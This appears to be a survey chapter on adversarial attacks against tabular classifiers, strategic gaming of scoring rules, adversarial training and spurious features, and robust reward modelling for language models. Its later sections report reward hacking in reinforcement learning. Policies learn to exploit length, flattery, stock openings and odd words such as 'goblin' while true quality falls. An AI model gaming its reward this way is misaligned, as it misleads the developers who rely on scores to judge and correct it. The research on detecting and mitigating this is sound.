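
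The credit results support only weak conclusions. The data set has 1,000 applicants, 700 of them good risks, so approving everyone would be right 70% of the time. The network with standard training was right on 69.7% of test applicants. The attack produced 155 altered applications, and the largest advantage of any non-uniform budget over the uniform one was 2.6 percentage points, or about four applications.

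### What an expert would notice

The attack in that credit experiment comes from Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*. They imagine a customer who falsifies a loan application that an expert may later read. The expert will check income and age carefully but may not care how many pets the customer has, so a cautious liar changes the pets. They measure how noticeable a change $r$ is by

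$$d_v(r) = \|r \odot v\|_p^2 ,$$

where $v_j$ is the importance an expert would give feature $j$. As a substitute for an expert's opinion, they use the absolute correlation between each feature and the label. Their attack, LowProFool, minimizes the loss for the desired answer plus a penalty on $\|r \odot v\|$, and keeps each feature within the range found in the data.

LowProFool changed the model's answer about 95% of the time on three financial data sets and 86% of the time on a fourth. DeepFool, an attack designed for images, succeeded almost every time. LowProFool's changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's in unweighted length, but consistently smaller when weighted by importance. The networks evidently responded to features that correlate only weakly with the label, which an attacker could exploit.

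LowProFool changes unimportant features most, whereas Erdemir and colleagues' correlation budget uses the same correlations to allow the largest changes to important ones. They were surprised that this budget was the best defence against LowProFool only at the two largest perturbation sizes, but a defence trained mostly on changes to an important feature like income has no obvious advantage against an attacker who changes an unimportant one, like the number of pets. An attacker has to balance how much a change affects the model against how likely someone is to notice it, and an importance score measures only one of these.

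### What an attack costs and earns

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, measure the attacker's budget in money. The attacker can make any feasible change from $x$ to $x'$ whose cost $c(x,x')$ is at most $\epsilon$. The total cost is the sum of the costs of changing each feature, and raising a value can cost more than lowering it. This also works for categorical features, such as switching from an Android phone to an iPhone, where a change has a price even though its size is otherwise hard to define.

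Attacks also differ in what they earn. A fraudulent payment of \$2,000 justifies more effort than one of \$200. If $g(x)$ is the gain from a successful attack and the attacker wants a profit of at least $\tau$, the budget for that example is

$$\epsilon(x) = g(x) - \tau .$$

With $\tau = \$50$, the attacker can spend up to \$150 on the smaller payment and \$1,950 on the larger one. The defender doesn't need to know the exact costs, because a model that withstands attacks at underestimated costs also withstands them at the true costs.

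Kireev and colleagues build attacks by changing one feature at a time. At each step, they choose the change that moves the model's output the most per dollar, a score that reflects both how much the model relies on a feature and how easy the feature is to manipulate. Finding one attack this way can take seconds, which is too slow for training. During training, they therefore let categories take intermediate values, which turns the set of affordable changes into a weighted version of the $p = 1$ budget, and search that set with PGD.

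They compared their defences with a baseline that sets every changeable feature to zero in both training and testing. No attack within the assumed limits can affect the baseline, so adversarial training is worthwhile only if it produces a more accurate model.

| Data set | All features | Changeable features set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Card payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
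| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

For Twitter bots, dropping the features barely reduces accuracy, so Kireev and colleagues didn't test any other defence. On the other two data sets, another defence could improve on dropping the features. An attacker could turn nearly every payment in the test data into a successful attack on one of the undefended networks, with an average profit of \$125.

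Training with the same cost limit for every example worked when the attacker's budget was no larger than expected. On the payment data, however, training for a budget of \$30 lowered accuracy so much that setting the features to zero worked better. On home loans, training with a uniform limit gave little protection against attackers who spent in proportion to their gain, and at one setting it increased their average profit. Part of that increase could come from averaging only over successful attacks, since blocking attacks on small loans raises the average even if the attackers' total profit falls.

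Against profit-seeking attackers, training with a budget based on gain worked better than training with a fixed limit. For home loans, preparing only for attackers who wanted a profit of at least \$1 million cut their success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy. Against attackers with a fixed budget, the two methods did about equally well, so Kireev and colleagues recommend the gain-based budget when the attacker's aim is unknown.

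### People who respond to a published rule

Many people who change their features are not attackers in the usual sense. If a bank announces how it scores loan applications, honest applicants will also try to score well. Strategic classification, which Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016, studies this situation. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data*, write a person's response to a scoring rule $f$ as

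$$b_f(x) \in \arg\max_{x'} \big[f(x') - \lambda\, c(x,x')\big],$$

where $c$ is again the cost of the change and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters compared with the score. The bank then looks for the rule that minimizes the average of $\ell(f(b_f(x)), y)$. People pursue their own benefit here, so unlike an adversarial perturbation, a change can lower the loss if it gives a creditworthy applicant a higher score.

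Suppose everyone with a true score of at least 600 deserves a loan, the loan is worth \$1,000 to any applicant, and faking one extra point costs \$20. If the bank approves scores of 600 or more, anyone with a true score above 550 gains by faking the difference. The bank can respond by requiring 650, which only people with true scores above 600 can profitably reach. Its decisions are right again, but a deserving applicant with a true score of 610 must spend \$800 to fake 40 points. The solution also fails if some people can fake points for \$10 each, because they will get loans with true scores just above 550.

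These examples assume that the changes are gaming, meaning they raise the score without improving the outcome it is supposed to predict. Paying off a debt and hiding it both lower the debt on an application form, but only paying it off makes the applicant more likely to repay a new loan. Debt is therefore manipulable, but a drop in reported debt can also reflect a real improvement.

The formulas above keep the label $y$ fixed when $x$ changes. If an applicant has really improved, the old label is wrong, and training on it does the same damage as a false accept. A model that learned to ignore debt because some applicants hide it would also give the others less reason to pay it off. Lv and colleagues cite research that uses causal models to separate improvement from gaming. An ordinary training set isn't enough to separate them on its own, because it records each person once and doesn't show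 what happened after they changed.

### Tabular foundation models

Lv and colleagues study gaming in models such as TabPFN, a network pretrained on many synthetic tables. Given a table of labelled examples and a new row, TabPFN predicts the row's label without changing its weights. It is pretrained on the assumption that the examples and the new row come from the same distribution. If people have gamed the model by adjusting their features, that assumption is false, and Lv and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the share of manipulated rows rose.

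Their method, SPN, adds corrupted examples to the table instead of retraining the network. It simulates how the person in a labelled example would respond to the model, then adds the altered copy with its original label, so the table contains pairs that differ only by gaming. SPN was more accurate than TabPFN and several tree-based models under manipulation, and most of the benefit came from the first 50 or so examples. It also beat TabPFN when people responded differently from the simulation, for instance when their costs varied or they misjudged the rule.

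On eight data sets without manipulation, SPN's score for ranking positives above negatives was at most 0.3 points below TabPFN's. That small loss is encouraging because a defender rarely knows how many people will game a rule. But the competing models received only unmanipulated examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much they would have improved if given the same altered copies. The simulation also kept labels fixed when inputs changed, so it treated every change as gaming.

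### Adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features

All these defences assume that training against harmful changes makes a model more reliable. For spurious features, it can do the opposite. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected outlines of the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs and added noise either to the object or to its background. If accuracy is $a_{\text{fg}}$ with a noisy object and $a_{\text{bg}}$ with a noisy background, and $\bar a$ is the average of the two, their measure of reliance on the object is

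$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)} .$$

A model with 80% accuracy when the background is noisy and 60% when the object is noisy scores 0.33. The division makes it possible to compare models with different overall tolerance for noise.

Adversarially trained ResNets (a common type of image network) scored lowest of all the groups tested, much lower than ResNets with ordinary training. The size of the training budget made little difference. Adversarially trained ResNets were also among the models that lost the most accuracy when grey replaced the background. Grad-CAM heat maps overlapped the objects about equally in all the models, so checking only the heat maps would not have revealed the difference. Singla and colleagues' measurements on Salient ImageNet are consistent with these results.

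Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain this with linear regression. The target $Y$ is a weighted sum of core features plus noise, with weights $\theta^{\text{opt}}$. The spurious features correlate with the core ones but add no information once the core features are known, so ordinary training with enough data ignores them. An attacker who can change the input by $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$ increases the size of the model's error by exactly $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. For normally distributed data, the average loss under attack is

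$$\big(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\big)\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the ordinary squared loss. Adversarial training therefore accepts a little more ordinary error in exchange for a smaller $\|\theta\|_q$, and moving weight to spurious features can make $\|\theta\|_q$ smaller.

Suppose a spurious feature nearly duplicates the core feature. The table shows $\|\theta\|_q$ when the core feature has all the weight, when the two share it, and when they share it but the spurious feature has three times the scale and so needs only a third of the weight.

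| Limit on the attacker | What $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ measures | Core only | Shared | Shared, larger spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change ($p=1$) | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Length of the change ($p=2$) | Length of the weight vector | 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Largest single change ($p=\infty$) | Sum of the weights' sizes | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Under the first two limits, sharing the weight among more features helps the model because the attacker has to divide the budget among them. Under the third, the attacker can change every feature by the full $\epsilon$ at once, so sharing helps only if the spurious feature has the larger scale. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the best weights for two core and three spurious features. Redundant cues strengthen the effect of a length limit. If a hundred copies of a spurious feature share the weight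 equally, the length of the weight vector falls to 0.1.

They then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, half with a limit on the perturbation's length and half with a limit on its largest change. On ImageNet-9, the accuracy gap between images with backgrounds from the correct class and images with random backgrounds was larger than after ordinary training for nine of the ten networks with the length limit, but for only five of the ten with the other limit. In the most extreme case they report, random backgrounds cut accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% after ordinary training. On Waterbirds, where they retrained only the final layer, the gap between usual and unusual backgrounds grew for all ten networks with the length limit and six of the other ten.

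A test of robustness to attacks may not reveal this problem. Moayeri and colleagues tinted small photographs red or green to match their class and trained networks on them with ordinary training. The more closely the tint matched the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as tint and class were related in the same way in the test images. A security team that measured only accuracy under attack would see the networks' reliance on tint as an improvement.

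### When the effect reverses

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which adversarial perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious feature. They studied classification with one core and one spurious feature, each forming two normally distributed clusters. The core cluster always matches the label and the spurious cluster matches it with probability $\zeta$. They measured how easy each feature is to learn by its separability,

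$$m = \mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu ,$$

where the clusters are centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and have covariance $\Sigma$. To keep the mathematics manageable, they trained one linear classifier on clean data, used it to perturb the data, and trained a second classifier on the result. They then compared the two on test data where the spurious feature was no longer linked to the label.

Perturbations with a limit on their length generally made the second classifier worse. Perturbations with a limit on the largest change improved it over a wide range of separabilities when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, they helped only if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. Both kinds of perturbation could do harm if the spurious feature was easier to separate and the correlation was strong.

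A rough calculation suggests why the strength of the link between the spurious feature and the label matters. Suppose both features have clusters at 2 and $-2$, and the perturbation moves each feature by 0.5 toward the wrong class. The core feature's average signal falls from 2 to 1.5, a loss of 25%. A spurious feature that matches the label 70% of the time has an average signal of only 0.8, so it loses 63%. At 95%, its signal is 1.8 and it loses 28%, so the relative strength of the two features barely changes. If its clusters were at 3 and $-3$, it would lose only 19% and become stronger relative to the core feature. A perturbation with a length limit is proportional to the classifier's weights, so it most weakens the feature that the classifier uses most, which may well be the core one.

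Experiments on synthetic data with two features matched the theory, including when Wang and colleagues updated the perturbations throughout training. They did not test real images, where separability is hard to measure. Their results fit the earlier finding that limiting a perturbation's largest change is less risky than limiting its length, but practitioners can't use them to tell in advance which case applies.

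### Shaping the budget to avoid the trade-off

The linear model also shows what a non-uniform budget could do about this problem. The following results come from direct calculation with Moayeri and colleagues' setup, not from a published experiment. Replacing the length limit with $\|\Omega\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$ changes the attacker's term from $\epsilon\|\theta\|_2$ to $\epsilon\|\Omega^{-\top}\theta\|_2$. With the covariance budget, this equals

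$$\epsilon\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta} ,$$

which is $\epsilon$ times the standard deviation of the model's predictions. Spreading weight over a hundred copies of a cue barely reduces this quantity, because the copies rise and fall together. Among all models whose predictions have a given standard deviation, a multiple of $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ has the lowest ordinary error. Adversarial training then shrinks the core weights and leaves the spurious ones at zero.

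The covariance has to include the variation that the copies share. In classification, copies that have only the label in common look independent within a single class, so a budget based on harmless examples alone lets the model spread its weight across the copies again. Erdemir and colleagues used this version in their PDF experiment. Even a budget based on the full covariance only prevents new reliance on spurious features. If the core features are noisy and ordinary training already uses a spurious feature, this budget shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so the model relies on that feature as much as before relative to the others.

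A mask can reduce existing reliance on spurious features if it covers the right features. If the attacker can change only spurious features, training penalizes only the weights on those features, and $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ remains the best solution. Heo and colleagues trained this way, perturbing only image regions that people had marked as irrelevant. If the attacker can change only core features, such as the wording of a spam message, training moves weight to correlated features that the attacker can't change. Some of those may be spurious, such as the country a message comes from. Relying on them makes the filter harder to evade but less reliable when ordinary traffic changes.

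## Reward models that ignore length, formatting and flattery

Loan applicants may alter their answers to suit a bank's scoring rule. Training a language model against a learned score has much the same effect, although nobody intends it. The score comes from a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number for the response's quality. Developers train it on pairs of responses that people have compared. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

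$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A lead of 1 point means a probability of 73%, and a lead of 0.1 means 52.5%.

The reward model then takes the place of human judges. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the language model, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible result is

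$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose 1% of the starting model's responses open with "Okay", and the reward model adds 0.1 points for that opening but otherwise scores these responses like the rest. With $\beta = 0.02$, the odds of the opening rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, so its share of responses goes from 1% to 60%. A bias that would hardly affect a comparison of two ordinary responses can therefore affect most of what the model writes.

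Length, lists and flattery are spurious features because they can accompany good answers without making them good. A language model can increase any of them without improving its answer. Researchers call it reward hacking when this raises the score while the quality of the responses stagnates or falls.

### How strongly reward models favour surface features

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured these biases in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by having a language model rewrite responses to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, without changing the rest of the content. They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. The models they tested preferred the list version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Averaged over the five features, reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement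 exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. It was only about 15% for lists because people liked the lists too, so a strong preference for a feature is not always an error.

The bias was stronger in the models than in people. Across the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with a reward model's preferences. The training data explain part of this, because when only one response in a training pair used a list, people had chosen that response 65.5% of the time.

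Efforts to remove reward models' best-known bias, a preference for long answers, have sometimes reversed it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of either 171 or 477 words. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long. All five models also penalized expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

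Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and doubt by finding a matching direction in the reward model's internal representation and removing it. This did not work well for flattery or for a preference for the writing style of particular language models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) found that, on a significant share of prompts, reward models of various designs gave higher average scores to responses that agreed with a user's misconception than to responses that corrected it.

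### Recombining prompts and responses

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) proposed an early general remedy, robust reward model training, in *RRM*. It treats a feature as spurious if someone could recognize it without reading the prompt. Examples are length, bold type and a stock opening phrase. The method needs no list of biases and no edits to the text.

Each training example has a prompt, a response people chose and a response they rejected. RRM shuffles the data twice to match each example with two others, which supply four responses written for other prompts. This gives 14 new comparisons for the original prompt. In eight of them, only one response was written for the prompt, and RRM labels it the winner even if people rejected it in the original pair. In the other six, neither response was written for the prompt, and RRM labels the pair a tie.

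Chosen and rejected responses win equally often and lose equally often in the first eight comparisons, so length no longer predicts the winner there, even if chosen responses tend to be longer. The same is true of other accidental features, because a response keeps them in every comparison. Nobody has to find or list them. Liu and colleagues took a random half of the new comparisons and kept those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This increased the training set from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million.

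However, the new labels don't stop a reward model from giving a bonus for length only when a response fits the prompt. Such a model would get every new comparison right, because a response that fits would still score higher than one that doesn't, and two that don't fit would tie. But it could still use length to choose between two responses that fit. RRM's rule also doesn't treat flattery as spurious, because whether a response agrees with a particular user depends on the prompt.

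RRM reduced the preference for length. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose by 14 points on difficult chat examples but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning.

Liu and colleagues also used the reward models to guide a language model in two ways. Best-of-$N$ selection generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of better and worse responses, here the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest out of five. The table shows how often the resulting responses beat GPT-4's on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, with and without a statistical correction for length. ODIN is an earlier method that separates length from quality inside the reward model.

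| Reward model | Use | Win rate corrected for length | Uncorrected win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best of 8 | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| RRM | Best of 8 | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best of 64 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

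The large gains in the corrected win rate come with much shorter responses, and the uncorrected win rate rose by only two to five points. Under DPO, ODIN, which deals with length alone, raised the corrected win rate by about 15 points, compared with 19 for RRM. Most of the measured benefit could therefore come from dealing with length.

An experiment with a planted phrase gives better evidence that RRM works on other features. Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen training responses, then added it at random to candidates for best-of-$N$ selection. The ordinary reward model favoured candidates with the phrase, and RRM was less affected by it.

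### Editing what should matter

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) contrasts RRM, which weakens the influence of spurious features, with Crome, which strengthens the influence of core ones. Crome, introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), relies on a large language model to judge importance by identifying the attributes that determine the quality of an answer to the question, such as factual accuracy or relevance.

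The same language model then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one of those attributes while changing as little else as possible. Crome labels the better version the winner, so the label changes along with the core feature, as in the edited reviews of Kaushik and colleagues.

A rewrite can also change something spurious. Making an answer more accurate may make it longer, for example, and the reward model could then learn to prefer length. Crome therefore takes both the original and the rewritten pairs, attaches an unrelated question to each, and labels the result a tie. It never edits the spurious features directly. For a tie, the loss is

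$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. This loss is lowest when the scores are equal. As in RRM, a filter keeps mainly the comparisons on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain.

The table shows percent accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, with the same original comparisons as training data.

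| Method | Average | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Crome's advantage depended on the underlying model. With Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged only 1.1 points higher than RRM and scored 3.1 points lower on difficult chat.

Srivastava and colleagues also changed the test inputs in 23 ways that preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. Crome was more accurate than the other methods on 21 of the 23. But the changes reduced Crome's accuracy by 19.8% of its original value and RRM's by 21.5%, so much of Crome's lead came from being more accurate on the original inputs. Every version of Crome trained with ties, including one that used simple paraphrases as ties, did better than one trained only on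 the edited attributes. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, which would make it a false accept.

A theorem about high-dimensional data supports the method. In an idealized model where quality depends on a few core attributes, the error in estimating their effects grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. Going from a thousand spurious attributes to a million requires only about twice as many edited examples to keep the part of the error bound that depends on this number the same. The theorem assumes that each edit changes exactly one core attribute and no spurious ones. Real rewrites don't meet that condition, which is why Crome needs the ties.

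Srivastava and colleagues used best-of-$N$ selection to measure the effect on language models. With four candidates per prompt, GPT-4 preferred the response Crome selected in 28% of cases and the one the ordinary reward model selected in 14%. With 32 candidates, the figures were 45% and 22%. Crome therefore won about two thirds of the cases where GPT-4 had a preference, and this share did not shrink as selection became stronger. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge here, because Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models used as evaluators also favour flattery and vagueness more than people do.

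### Augmentation against named biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried a more direct method. They took pairs of responses in which neither showed a given bias, rewrote the rejected response to add it, and kept the original chosen response as the preferred one. After further training on these pairs, the reward model's disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

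In every new pair, the response with the added feature loses, so the reward model learns to penalize the feature instead of ignoring it. A penalty is more appropriate for vagueness than for lists. The original models favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery somewhat less often than people did, so the extra training overcorrected. Including each feature equally often in winning and losing responses would be a better way to train the model to ignore it.

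*DynaCF* uses edited responses only to measure the model's reliance on surface features. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, apply fixed rules to neutralize the formatting, tone or wordiness of the chosen response. The importance score $s$ for a training pair is the average change in the chosen response's lead, plus a penalty for edits that make it lose. The pair's weight in training is then

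$$w=\max(0.1,\;1-s).$$

If an edit cuts the lead from 2.0 to 1.4, the score is 0.6 and the pair keeps 40% of its weight. Weighting pairs this way raised a small reward model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where superficial cues are less reliable. Computing the scores only once, before training, lowered accuracy to 38.5% because the model had not yet learned the shortcuts the scores were meant to detect.

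Other researchers have automated the search for biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used 50 scored pairs to identify six suspicious preferences in a reward model, including ones for redundant elaboration and prestigious language. Training on data built from such findings improved three reward models on two tests of bias. Automation makes it easier to list the features to cover, but the list still includes only biases that happened to appear in the first 50 pairs.

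### When optimization finds something else

Best-of-$N$ selection is a mild test of a reward model because it can make any response at most $N$ times as likely. With $N = 64$, a habit found in 0.1% of responses can appear in at most 6.4% of those selected. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each round starts from the habits that the previous round strengthened.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) test augmentation under this pressure most directly in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a language model as a counsellor for 200 steps, with 512 responses per step, against a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward model's score kept rising, but quality on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew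 from almost none to about 60%. When they trained a model to write stories against a different reward model, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the counselling reward model. A language model had described 20 bad habits that appeared during training, such as stacking several questions or explaining a technique at length. They built about 15,000 new comparisons between responses to the same prompt, in which a response with none of these habits beat one that had at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original examples and retrained the reward model.

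The repair did not stop reward hacking. In a new training run, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. The habits were mostly different from the original ones, many of which had made replies too long. The new ones included ending a conversation with a single word such as "Night." Accuracy on held-out human comparisons had barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so it could not have been used to predict the failure.

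This is strong evidence against relying on a fixed list, though it comes from one task. The repair could also have carried over biases that nobody had listed, because the winning responses had to score in the top quarter according to the old reward model. RRM and Crome might do better because they don't depend on a list of spurious features. But their published tests used DPO on a fixed set of responses or best-of-$N$ selection, so it is unclear whether their gains would survive long reinforcement learning.

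In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show how correcting one bias can strengthen another, as happened with shortcuts in UrbanCars. They subtracted a penalty for length from the reward while training a small language model. As the penalty increased, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels. This is probably because leaving out expressions of doubt shortens an answer and also raises the reward model's score.

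Benchmarks for reward models can miss this problem because they score a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues constructed four cases with the same reward model, correction and benchmark data but different starting language models. The correction improved the final language model in two cases, though in one it also affected another bias. In the third case, the language model exploited a different feature instead and did not improve, and in the fourth its quality fell. Every score computed from the benchmark data was the same in all four cases. Telling the cases apart requires measuring the true quality of the trained language models' responses and the other biases in them. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods and found none for which all of this evidence was reported.

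Even then, someone has to know which other biases to measure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a feature that few people would have listed. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same problem in 76.2% of the data sets it checked. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The reward applied only to responses with the personality, but the habit also spread to responses without it.

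Baldo and colleagues address this by extending the list throughout training. Every five steps, their method, Dynalize, gives a language model 32 recent responses with their scores and asks it to identify undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour. A second model checks all new responses for these habits, and each one found lowers the response's score by 0.5 points. With Dynalize, the counselling model finished at 3.80 on MindEval instead of 3.37, and the story-writing model at 60.5 instead of 54.8 on a creative writing benchmark. Dynalize also did better than training on the reward alone when both used the repaired reward model. However, it can penalize a habit only after the habit has appeared in several responses, and the most common habits persisted at low rates until the end of training.
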